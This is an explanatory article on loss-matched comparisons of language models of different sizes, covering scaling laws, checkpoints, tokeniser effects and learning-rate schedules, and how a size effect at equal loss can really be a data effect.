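# Comparing neural networks of different sizes and training stages at equal loss

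## Model size, training progress and loss

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights step by step to improve the network's predictions on example data, and the loss measures how bad those predictions are. Larger networks usually reach a lower loss than smaller ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size from the effects of having learned the task better. In a loss-matched comparison, researchers try to separate these effects by choosing versions of the networks with equal loss on the same data, within some tolerance, and checking which differences remain.

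Suppose two language models, programs that predict the next word of a text, are trained on the same text in the same order. They have the same number of layers, but one is four times as wide as the other. After training, 9 percent of the units in the wide network have specialised, meaning that each responds to one recognisable kind of input, such as dates or French words. In the narrow network, the share is 3 percent. The wide network also has the lower loss, 3.0 against 3.4. These two measurements fit two explanations. Specialisation may require more width than the narrow network has, or units may specialise as a network gets better at predicting, in which case the narrow network may not have improved enough.

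### What counts as internal structure

Internal structure is any measurable organisation inside a network. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, and revises that vector through a stack of layers. An attention head is a small component of a layer that carries information from some tokens to others. Some heads have a function that is easy to describe. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn an item in a familiar sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or a number into the number after it.

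The same heads also illustrate a second kind of structure, the feature direction. This is a direction in vector space that represents one property, and vectors that point further along it have more of that property. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads rely on "mod 10" features, which group numbers by their last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 go together. Larger-scale structure includes circuits, which are groups of components that carry out one computation together, and the number of dimensions that a network's vectors actually use. A network may store more features than its vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

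Gould and colleagues note that successor heads also do other work, so "one job" is a simplification. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) covers three models that can all continue such sequences, but the attention pattern researchers use to recognise a successor head differs between them. Any count of specialised parts therefore depends partly on the test for specialisation.

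### Size, width and checkpoints

Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, which depends partly on its width. Width is the number of units in a layer or, in a transformer, the length of the vector that one layer passes to the next. The term can be misleading because a transformer layer also has a wider intermediate stage, so *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) lists "model width" and "MLP width" separately.

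Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a handy approximation for a standard transformer:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The square comes from the layer's matrices, because a matrix that maps a vector of length d to another of length d has d² entries. Attention uses four of these in each layer, which makes 4d². The feed-forward part of the layer expands the vector to length 4d and shrinks it back to d, which adds 8d². The count leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.

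Doubling the width at a fixed depth therefore quadruples the parameters. The 12-layer models in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) have 84.9 million core parameters at width 768 and 339.7 million at width 1,536. Doubling the depth instead would only have doubled the number. A wider network can also have fewer parameters than a narrower one. By the same formula, a network with 6 layers of width 4,288 has about 1.3 billion parameters, while one with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion. Writers who call a network "larger" need to specify which of these quantities changed.

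A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. Checkpoints make loss matching practical because they let researchers study a network at an earlier stage, when its loss was higher than at the end. The models from *Pythia* (2023) are a standard resource for this work. They span several orders of magnitude in size and were all trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each intermediate checkpoint to the exact data the model had been trained on by then.

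### Loss, perplexity and the entropy floor

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in twenty costs 3.0. (The nat is the unit that belongs to natural logarithms, as the bit belongs to logarithms in base 2.) The model's loss is the average over all positions. In the notation of Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, slightly simplified, the loss on a sequence of T + 1 tokens is

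L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), summed over n from 1 to T.

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, exp(L). The wide network above, at 3.0 nats, has a perplexity of about 20, and the narrow one, at 3.4 nats, about 30. A perplexity of 20 means the model does as well, on average, as if it had narrowed each choice to 20 equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Equal differences in loss correspond to equal ratios of perplexity, so a gap of 0.1 nats is always a gap of about 10 percent in perplexity.

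No language model can bring its loss on new text down to zero. After "Her sister's name was", many continuations are possible, and no amount of skill settles which one the writer chose. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, split the loss accordingly:

cross-entropy loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence between data and model

The entropy is the expected loss of an ideal predictor, which uses the true probabilities. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the extra expected loss from using the wrong ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that only two tokens can come next and that they are equally likely. The entropy is then 0.69 nats. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.92 nats, of which 0.22 is divergence. Henighan and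 colleagues call the entropy, or entropy floor, the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that extra parameters and data shrink only the divergence.

The loss floor depends on how much context the predictor may use. Cagnetta and colleagues define a separate floor for each number of preceding tokens. The floor falls as that number grows, because a longer stretch of text rules out more continuations. Two networks that read contexts of different lengths therefore have different floors.

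Nobody can compute the floor directly for natural language. Henighan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of it. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated it at 1.69 nats per token for their data. Their estimate is the constant term of a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. It is an extrapolation and applies to one way of splitting text into tokens. For artificial data, however, a researcher who wrote the process that generates the data can often calculate its entropy.

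### Training loss and held-out loss

The floor applies to text the network has not seen. On text it has seen, a network can get a loss below the floor by memorising. If it has memorised the sentence in which the sister's name was Ottilie, it can predict "Ottilie" with near certainty, even though the preceding words don't indicate the name. Researchers therefore distinguish between the training loss, measured on the data the network learns from, and the held-out loss (or validation loss), measured on data kept out of training.

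Training loss and test loss nearly coincide when the network sees each token only once. The network makes its predictions on each batch before updating its weights on that batch, so in a single pass the training loss is in effect measured on new text. A single batch gives a noisy estimate, so researchers average over neighbouring steps. Hoffmann and colleagues use this smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss because their runs use fewer tokens than the corpus contains. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) checks the same assumption and finds that the training and validation losses agree to roughly the sampling error of the validation loss. The small mismatch comes from that sampling error and from the averaging, which includes predictions made with slightly older weights.

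This argument fails when training data is repeated. On a second pass, the network has already adjusted its weights to the tokens it is predicting, so the training loss partly measures memorization. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) describes the contrast using two hypothetical worlds. In the "Ideal World", every step uses fresh samples, so training directly reduces the loss over the whole population of possible data, while in the "Real World", samples are reused and training reduces the loss over a finite dataset.

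At first the difference may be slight, because patterns that help on the collection also help on other data. With more passes, fewer such patterns are left to learn. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, describe two opposing effects of further training on reused data: the network continues to fit the data, but it can also amplify noise specific to that dataset. The training loss then keeps falling while the validation loss reaches a minimum and starts to rise. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the same rise as a drift towards memorisation.

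Most pretraining of language models assumes a single pass over a large web corpus, according to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026). This is only approximately true, and probably becoming less so, because repeated data are increasingly hard to avoid, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). Even the 1.4-trillion-token training run for Chinchilla, the main model of Hoffmann and colleagues, made 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia data. Where repetition is substantial, two networks with the same training loss may differ considerably in how well they predict new text, so a comparison at equal loss has to use held-out data.

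### Capacity and optimisation progress

If the researcher keeps training the narrow network, its loss falls slowly from 3.4 to 3.2 and then stays there, however much new text it is trained on. The wide network also had a loss of 3.2 at one point on its way to 3.0, and a checkpoint from that point exists. The narrow network now has the same loss as that checkpoint, but it has converged and cannot improve with more training of the same kind, whereas the wide network had not finished training.

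Capacity is what a network of a given size could represent with the best possible weights, whether or not training finds them. Optimisation progress is how far training has brought a network towards the lowest loss it can reach. At a loss of 3.2 nats, the narrow network is close to its lowest reachable loss, while the wide one is further from its own.

Hoffmann and colleagues formalize the distinction by splitting the loss into three terms. The first is the entropy floor, which is the loss of the ideal predictor. The second is the gap between the ideal predictor and the transformer with N parameters that has the lowest expected loss, and it results from limited capacity. The third is the gap between that transformer and the trained network, and it results from training for a finite number of steps on a finite amount of data.

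However, a flat loss curve does not show that training has found the best member of the set. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur separate representational capacity, the family of functions that a model could express, from effective capacity, which may be smaller because optimisation is imperfect. Nakkiran and colleagues discuss an example from image recognition. They compare a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, with a fully connected counterpart that can represent every function the first can. After training on the same images, the convolutional network does much better on new ones. The fully connected network could represent the better solution, but training did not find it. The narrow network's plateau at 3.2 nats might therefore be the lowest loss possible at its size, or only the lowest that this training method reaches at that size.

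Stopping training early is also common. Kaplan and colleagues recommend spending a fixed computing budget on training a very large model and stopping well short of convergence. Large models trained this way would still improve with more training.

### Three explanations of a learned structure

The wide network's specialised units have three possible explanations. If the cause is capacity, the narrow network lacks them because it needs its few units for features that reduce the loss more, and longer training will not change that. If the cause is optimisation progress, units specialise at a certain stage of learning, and a network of either width will develop them once it reaches that stage. If the cause is the data seen, a unit that responds to French words, for example, may form only after the network has trained on many French words, whatever its width and however low its loss on everything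 else.

Learning theory divides the error of a trained predictor in a similar way. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) divides it into approximation error, which comes from restricting the set of candidate functions; estimation error, which comes from using a finite sample instead of the full distribution; and optimisation error, which comes from solving the training problem only approximately. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same division but calls the second part "statistical error". The three parts correspond roughly to capacity, data and progress. The parallel is limited because the theory divides up a loss, and a structure inside a network need not affect the loss at all.

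Training progress and data are especially hard to separate in language models. In a single pass over the data, every training step uses new text, so a network trained for twice as long has also processed twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues combine the two in one term of their decomposition. The explanations can also be true at the same time, for instance if a structure needs both a certain width and a certain number of examples.

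In the original hypothetical example, the data could not explain the difference between the networks because both had been trained on the same text. When the researcher instead matches them at a loss of 3.2 nats, the data could explain a difference, since the narrow network needed much more text than the wide one to reach that loss. Any structure that depends on the amount of training text could therefore be more developed in the narrow network.

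## How a comparison at equal loss works

Researchers separate the effects of width and extra training text by comparing networks of several sizes at many checkpoints and recording how many tokens each network had processed by each checkpoint.

### The procedure

Let N be the number of parameters in a network and D the number of tokens it has processed so far. Every checkpoint has its own N and D, and the researcher measures two things on it. One is the held-out loss, L(N, D). The other is a structure measure, S(N, D), which is any number that describes internal structure, such as the share of units that have specialised. The steps are:

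1. Train networks of several sizes on the same text in the same order, with the same tokeniser and training method.
2. Save checkpoints often, especially early in training.
3. Measure L and S on every checkpoint, using the same held-out text and the same test inputs for all sizes.
4. Pick a loss that every size reaches, and take from each size the checkpoint closest to it.
5. Compare S across those checkpoints, then repeat at other losses.

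Researchers often plot S against L for every checkpoint and draw one curve per network size. The curves can then be compared at equal loss along any vertical line. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made such plots for test scores instead of internal structure in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained networks with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores on 12 datasets against training loss, the points from the three sizes fell on the same curve.

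They also tried a version that used more compute, in which they trained 28 smaller networks from scratch, each to its own planned number of tokens between 33 and 500 billion. They plotted only the final checkpoints, which, unlike intermediate ones, come from the end of the learning-rate schedule. Both versions showed the same trend, although the smaller networks' intermediate checkpoints scattered more widely around it.

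A comparison at equal loss needs early checkpoints because large networks pass through high losses quickly. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) follows transformers of four sizes through training and finds that the larger ones reduce their loss earlier. In the same experiment, the error on held-out data rose again late in training, most clearly in the larger networks. When the loss falls and then rises, a network can reach the same loss twice, so the researcher has to choose between two checkpoints. The earlier one is usually better because the network has begun to overfit by the later one.

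### What other comparisons hold fixed

The most common alternative is a comparison at equal tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style networks of three widths with the same text, token budget and optimisation settings. Their structure measure scores how well one attention head can replace another. They switch off a head and measure how far the network's predictions shift, then scale another head's output up or down to bring the predictions as close as possible to the originals. If switching off the first head shifts the predictions by 0.010 and the best adjustment of the second reduces the shift to 0.008, the second head has reduced the shift by a fifth and scores 0.2. The network's overall score is the best available substitute's score, averaged over heads and inputs.

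| Width | Parameters | Substitutability score |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 77 million | 0.188 |
| 768 | 124 million | 0.213 |
| 1,152 | 250 million | 0.252 |

The score rises with width, and the amount of text can't explain this because all three networks trained on the same amount. But the wider networks also reached a lower validation loss, so this comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of better learning.

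In a second sweep, Chen and colleagues kept the width at 768 and trained networks with 9, 12 and 18 layers. The loss again fell as the networks grew, but the scores were 0.241, 0.213 and 0.215. Both sweeps include the network with 12 layers and width 768. The 9-layer network and the narrowest network both have a higher loss than this shared network, but the 9-layer network has a higher score and the narrowest has a lower one. The score therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with the loss across these networks. With three networks in each sweep the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the score depends on the network's shape as well as its loss.

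Repeating each run with different random starting weights doesn't remove the problem. In *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-layer transformer at six widths, from 512 to 3,072, with eight random seeds per width and a fixed token budget. They measured how well the gradients from different text samples agree in direction, where a gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in a network's internal vectors. The measure rose from about 3 or 4 in the narrowest networks to about 9 or 10 in the widest. With eight seeds per width, this trend is unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. However, gradients also change as a network learns, and wider networks normally have a lower loss after the same number of tokens, so the trend could come from the extra width or from the wider networks having learned more.

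In a comparison at equal compute, researchers train each network with the same number of arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a network ten times as large gets a tenth of the tokens. This comparison is useful for deciding how to allocate a computing budget, but less useful for explaining structure, because size and tokens both change and, as Du and colleagues point out, the same compute can still lead to different losses.

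What a comparison at the end of training holds fixed depends on how the developer decided when to stop. The Pythia networks all trained on the same text, so comparing their final checkpoints compares them at equal tokens. Other developers set the token budget in proportion to size. *How to Loop Your Transformer*, for example, trains a network with 135 million parameters, excluding its input embedding, on about 5.4 billion tokens, or 40 per parameter. At the same ratio, a network ten times as large would get 54 billion tokens, so a difference between the two could come from size, data or loss.

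The end of training can also be unrepresentative. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) tracks how small language models of different widths arrange their internal vectors. Early in training, inputs with related meanings have similar vectors. Later, the arrangement depends more on which output each input calls for. Models of width 64 and 128 had a stronger arrangement by meaning at its early peak than narrower models did, but then lost more of it. A researcher who looked only at the finished networks would conclude that narrow models organise inputs by meaning more than wide ones do, although the opposite was true at the early peak.

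Finished networks sometimes have nearly equal losses by chance. Chen and colleagues also measured two published versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters, a loss of 3.094 on their test text, and a substitutability score of 0.137. BERT-Large has 335 million parameters, a loss of 3.102, and a score of 0.180. The difference in scores is a residual size effect, meaning a difference between sizes that remains when the losses match. It is weak evidence about size, because Chen and colleagues computed the scores on only 32 texts and didn't control how the two models were trained.

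### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a structure develops during training, so that S rises. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern when the researcher plots S for several model sizes, first against loss and then against the number of tokens.

| What S depends on | S plotted against loss | S plotted against tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | Curves for all sizes coincide | Curves separate, with larger networks higher |
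| Size alone | Curves separate into flat lines, one per size | Curves separate into flat lines, one per size |
| Size and loss | Curves separate | Curves usually separate |
| Tokens alone | Curves separate, with smaller networks higher | Curves for all sizes coincide |
| Size and tokens | Curves usually separate | Curves separate |

In the first row, larger networks are higher on the token plot because they reach a lower loss after the same amount of text. In the fourth row, smaller networks are higher on the loss plot because they need more text to reach the same loss. Some researchers suspect that induction heads, which are attention heads that help a network continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, follow this pattern.

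If models of different sizes follow separate curves when the structure is plotted against loss, loss isn't the only cause, but the plot doesn't show that size is another. The researcher also has to plot the structure against training tokens. If the curves coincide on that plot, the number of tokens is enough to explain the structure and size has no separate role.

A match at one loss can also be a coincidence. If size and training tokens both promote a structure, the effects of the larger network's size and the smaller network's extra text can cancel at one loss but not at others. A match over a wide range of losses is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

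### A worked example

A scaling law makes it possible to estimate how much text each size needs to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one to more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those runs from a published figure and fitted the same formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants had made the predictions worse. The formula is

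L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

and with the new constants it becomes

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The terms come from Hoffmann and colleagues, who split the loss into an entropy floor E, a size term that shrinks as N grows, and a data term that shrinks as D grows.

A network with 100 million parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of

1.817 + 0.796 + 0.356 = 2.97 nats.

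A network with 1 billion parameters has a size term of only 0.357. To end up at the same loss, it needs a data term of 0.794, which corresponds to about 2.2 billion tokens:

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.794 = 2.97 nats.

The two networks predict text equally well on average, but the small network's excess loss comes mostly from its limited size, while the large one's comes mostly from limited training. The small network has processed nine times as much text as the large one.

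Predicted losses for both sizes at both amounts of text show how the various comparisons relate:

| | 2.2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 3.41 | 2.97 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.97 | 2.53 |

A comparison at equal tokens uses two cells in the same column, whose losses differ by 0.44 nats. A comparison at about 20 tokens per parameter uses the top left and bottom right cells, whose losses differ by 0.88 nats. The loss-matched comparison uses the top right and bottom left cells.

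Those two networks also used about the same amount of compute, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is a coincidence of the sizes chosen. One is smaller than the best size for that budget and the other is larger. A network with 300 million parameters would reach 2.97 nats with 4.6 billion tokens and about 30 percent less compute than the smallest network. With a budget ten times as large, equal compute no longer gives equal loss. A network with 100 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens would reach 2.77 nats, while one with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would reach 2.53.

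The formula also shows how far matching can go. Even with unlimited text, the 100-million-parameter network can't get below 1.817 + 0.796 = 2.61 nats. The large network passes that level well before 20 billion tokens, and its later checkpoints have no partner of the smaller size. Close to the limit, the amounts of text become very unequal:

| Matched loss | Tokens, 100 million parameters | Tokens, 1 billion parameters | Ratio |
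|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 1.6 billion | 0.55 billion | 3 |
| 2.97 | 20 billion | 2.2 billion | 9 |
| 2.70 | 930 billion | 6.9 billion | 135 |

A researcher who wants to keep the difference in data small should therefore match the networks at a fairly high loss, although some structures may not have formed by then. The researcher also needs frequent checkpoints, because saving one only every 43 billion tokens would leave no checkpoint of the large network at any of these losses.

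These figures are rough. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula to the final losses of finished runs, whereas most loss-matched comparisons use mid-run checkpoints. A checkpoint at 2.2 billion tokens from a much longer run usually has a higher loss than a run planned to end there, so the checkpoint that actually matches would come somewhat later. The formula also fits poorly when there are very few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unusually high, and the large network at 3.50 nats is close to that range, with 0.55 tokens per parameter.

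The matching point doesn't depend much on which fit is right. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the small network has a loss of 2.96, and the large one reaches it after 2.1 billion tokens. The split of the excess loss between size and data depends more on the fit. With the original constants, the small network's data term is 0.48 instead of 0.36.

### Why a size effect at equal loss is also a data effect

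The problem in the worked example is general. At any stage where more parameters and more tokens both reduce the loss, a larger network needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a smaller one. If it had at least as many tokens as the smaller one, its loss would be lower. An equal-loss curve, the set of all combinations of parameter count N and token count D with the same loss, therefore slopes downwards on a plot of D against N.

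The scaling law gives the slope. Along an equal-loss curve, the changes in the size term and the data term have to cancel. If N grows by a small percentage, D has to shrink by k times that percentage, where

k = (a × A/N^a) / (b × B/D^b).

For the network with 100 million parameters and 20 billion tokens, k is about 2.1, so 1 percent more parameters makes up for about 2.1 percent fewer tokens. For the network with 1 billion parameters and 2.2 billion tokens, k is about 0.43. The larger network gains less from more parameters because its size is no longer the main limit on its loss.

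The same reasoning applies to the structure measure. Let S_N be the change in S for a small proportional increase in size at fixed tokens, and S_D the change for the same proportional increase in tokens at fixed size. When the researcher moves to a slightly larger network along an equal-loss curve, the change in S is

change in S at equal loss = S_N − k × S_D.

A loss-matched comparison measures this combination, not S_N alone. If tokens have no effect on the structure, S_D is zero and the result is purely an effect of size. If size has no effect, the result is −k × S_D, an effect of data that will look like an effect of size to anyone who doesn't check the token counts.

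Suppose the share of specialised units rises by one percentage point each time the amount of training text doubles, whatever the size of the network. Going from 2.2 to 20 billion tokens is a little over three doublings. At a loss of 2.97, the small network therefore has about three percentage points more specialised units than the large one. Without the token counts, a researcher could easily conclude that small networks encourage specialisation.

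Matching the losses more closely, even to the fourth decimal place, won't remove the difference in text, because that difference makes the losses equal.

### Comparing contours

Researchers can deal with much of this problem by measuring S over the whole plane of sizes and token counts instead of along one equal-loss curve. They then draw contours of equal loss and contours of equal S on the same map. If S depends only on the loss, the two sets of contours have the same shape. With size on the horizontal axis and tokens on the vertical axis, the S contours are vertical if S depends only on size and horizontal if it depends only on tokens.

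Most real cases probably fall in between. For a structure that grows with both size and tokens, if the S contours are steeper than the loss contours, size matters more relative to tokens for the structure than for the loss, so the larger network has the higher S at equal loss. If the S contours are shallower, tokens matter relatively more, and the smaller network has the higher S.

A comparison at equal loss requires a set of models whose size and number of training tokens vary independently. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained networks of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, with token budgets of 8, 32, 64 and 128 billion. A suite like this includes several token budgets for each size and several sizes for each budget.

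Even a small grid of two model sizes and two amounts of training text can change a conclusion. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compares two designs for a memory table attached to a language model. One design had a smaller advantage in the larger model, which looked like an effect of scale, but the larger model had also trained on more text. When the researchers tested each size with both 1.19 and 4.64 billion training tokens, the results suggested that the amount of text might explain most of the apparent effect. These controls used few runs and measured performance, not internal structure, but it is just as easy to mistake an effect of training for an effect of size when measuring structure.

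### Varying a third factor

With a fixed training method, model size N and the number of training tokens D together determine the loss L, apart from random variation between runs. Even if the contours of the structure S and the loss L coincide, S may depend on the loss itself, or it may depend directly on N and D in a combination that happens to have the same contours. Adding more sizes or checkpoints can't distinguish these possibilities, because N, D and L never vary independently.

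To separate them, researchers need to change something else that affects the loss, such as the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, on the same architecture. One version of Muon needed about 0.58 billion tokens to reach the validation loss that AdamW reached after 1 billion. This gives two checkpoints with the same size and loss but trained on different amounts of text. If S is the same in both, that supports an explanation based on loss. If S is higher in the AdamW network, the additional text may be the cause.

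The optimiser may be responsible too. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-style networks with eight feed-forward widths, all on 3.15 billion tokens. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance in a set of internal vectors. On their stricter version of the measure, doubling the feed-forward width multiplied the effective rank by about 1.2 with AdamW and about 1.8 with Muon, so the effect of size depended on the optimiser.

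Other training settings have similar side effects. Kulkarni and colleagues also varied the batch size (the amount of text in each update), the learning rate and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. They measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns a network's final vectors into scores for each possible next token. Among their 28-million-parameter networks with losses near 5, the effective rank varied from 40 to 80 on their scale. Larger batches consistently raised it and weaker weight decay lowered it, without a matching change in the loss.

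Even the number of attention heads per layer can matter. Chen and colleagues trained three networks with the same number of parameters and training tokens but 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. The losses were almost equal, between 3.571 and 3.578, but the substitutability score rose with the number of heads, from 0.201 to 0.258. Part of this rise is probably an artefact, because a head in the 24-head network has many more possible substitutes. When Chen and colleagues allowed only two candidate substitutes per head, the scores were 0.141, 0.124 and 0.137, with no steady trend.

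Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between networks with matched training settings. This is sensible for comparing sizes, but a researcher who never changes the settings can't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of size and tokens. A reasonable compromise is to train every size under each of several settings. The sizes remain comparable within each setting, and the researcher can check across settings whether S still follows the loss when the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss changes. Changing more than one kind of setting helps, because a relationship that holds for different optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates is less likely to be a side effect of any one of them.

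## Deciding that two losses are equal

A checkpoint's loss depends on the text, the tokeniser, the averaging method and the learning rate when it was saved, although the comparisons so far have treated it as a single, well-defined number. Any of these can make two networks look equally good when one is better. The comparison may then show a size effect that isn't there, or hide a real one.

### Training logs and held-out text

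The loss in the training log is the easiest to obtain, but a single batch is too noisy for close matching. If the average loss varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the loss on a batch of 1,000 sequences has a standard error of about 0.016 nats. A large held-out set reduces this error. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, scored all their networks on the same 204,800 sequences, which under the same assumption gives a standard error of about 0.001 nats. Using the same text for every network also helps, because a hard passage raises the loss of both networks being compared, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference.

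Smoothing the log reduces the noise but introduces a lag. Exponential smoothing mixes each new batch loss with the previous smoothed value:

smoothed loss = β × previous smoothed loss + (1 − β) × batch loss

With β = 0.99, the smoothed loss lags the true loss by about 100 steps. If the loss is falling by 0.0005 nats per step, as it might early in training, the smoothed value is about 0.05 nats too high. Later, when the loss falls a hundred times more slowly, the error is only 0.0005 nats. The error is larger for large networks because their loss is falling faster when it reaches a given value.

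Du and colleagues collected data on LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The intermediate checkpoints weren't available, so they read the training losses and test scores off published figures. Most points lay on one curve, but at losses above 1.8 the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. All the outliers came from the first 10 percent of its training tokens. Du and colleagues tentatively suggest that the outliers appeared because the published figures showed exponentially smoothed losses or scores.

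Smoothed scores are the more likely of the two explanations, because the model looks too bad for its loss. A lagging score would have this effect because it is too low, while a lagging loss is too high and would make the model look too good. Du and colleagues computed the Pythia models' losses themselves, and no such outlier appeared among those models.

### Different tokenisers and different text

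The loss per token also depends on how much text each token covers. Suppose two networks assign the same probability to a 1,000-byte passage, so each has a total loss of 700 nats. If one network's tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses are 2.8 and 3.5 nats per token.

| | 250 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.8 nats | 3.5 nats |
| Perplexity per token | 16 | 33 |
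| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Suppose two networks predict a passage equally well, but the first splits it into 250 tokens and the second into 200. The second can have twice the perplexity because each of its tokens covers more text. Matching the networks at 3.0 nats per token would be a mistake, because the first would then need 750 nats for the passage and the second only 600.

Bits per byte removes the dependence on token length:

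bits per byte = (loss per token in nats × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The conversion assumes that both tokenisers can represent every string in the text. Older word-level models often can't, and replace each unfamiliar word with a single "unknown" marker, which is easier to predict than the word itself. Using the same token count for both models doesn't correct for this. In *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020) scored several models on the same newspaper text and divided each model's total loss by the same count of 60,916 tokens. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four had a perplexity of 206 when trained on the Penn Treebank and 359 when trained on WikiText-2. Yet the WikiText-2 version agreed better with human readers about which words were predictable, with a correlation of 0.455 against 0.331. Hao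 and colleagues think the Penn Treebank models had low perplexities partly because of their small vocabulary and partly because they had also trained on newspaper text.

Changing the unit of loss doesn't make losses on different texts comparable. Du and colleagues recommend scoring models from different developers on one public validation set, with a correction for vocabulary size. Even then, a network whose training data resemble the validation set has an advantage. Comparisons of internal structure are safer between networks that share a tokeniser and a training corpus.

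### Loss that comes from the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it towards the end of training. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly. The loss declines slowly during the constant phase and drops sharply once the rate starts to fall.

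Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss landscape to a river valley to explain why the loss drops when the learning rate falls. Each position in the valley is a setting of the weights, and its height is the loss. The valley has steep sides and a river that slopes gently downhill. Because each batch is a sample of the data, the updates are noisy and throw the network from one hillside to the other while it slowly moves downstream. A high learning rate moves the network downstream faster but also keeps it higher up the sides. When the rate falls, the network settles towards the river, and the loss drops.

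For a simplified case with a straight river, they derive an approximate formula:

expected loss ≈ loss on the river + (d − 1) × η × σ² / 2

Here d is the number of weights, η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise in each steep direction. The second term, the hill component, is proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate roughly halves it.

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They blended the weights of two checkpoints from the constant phase in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. The loss formed a valley, lower in the middle than at the ends. When the two checkpoints came from the start and end of a decay, the loss only fell from the first to the second. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found the same two shapes in a language model with 160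 million parameters and in a small image classifier.

Besides the valley explanation, Belloni and colleagues discuss a rival account that derives the drop from the standard theory of convex (bowl-shaped) functions, and their measurements along the training path are largely consistent with it. The choice between the two matters little for loss matching, because under both, part of a checkpoint's loss comes from its current learning rate and goes away when the rate is lowered.

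Suppose a small network has finished its learning-rate decay at a loss of 3.00 nats. A network with 1 billion parameters also has a loss of 3.00, but its learning rate is still high, and decaying it would lower the loss to 2.92. The match is accidental because the large network is further along in training than its loss suggests. The refitted scaling law in the worked example above predicts that a network of that size needs about 2.0 billion tokens to finish at 3.00 nats and 2.6 billion to finish at 2.92. The large network has therefore had about a third too much training for the comparison.

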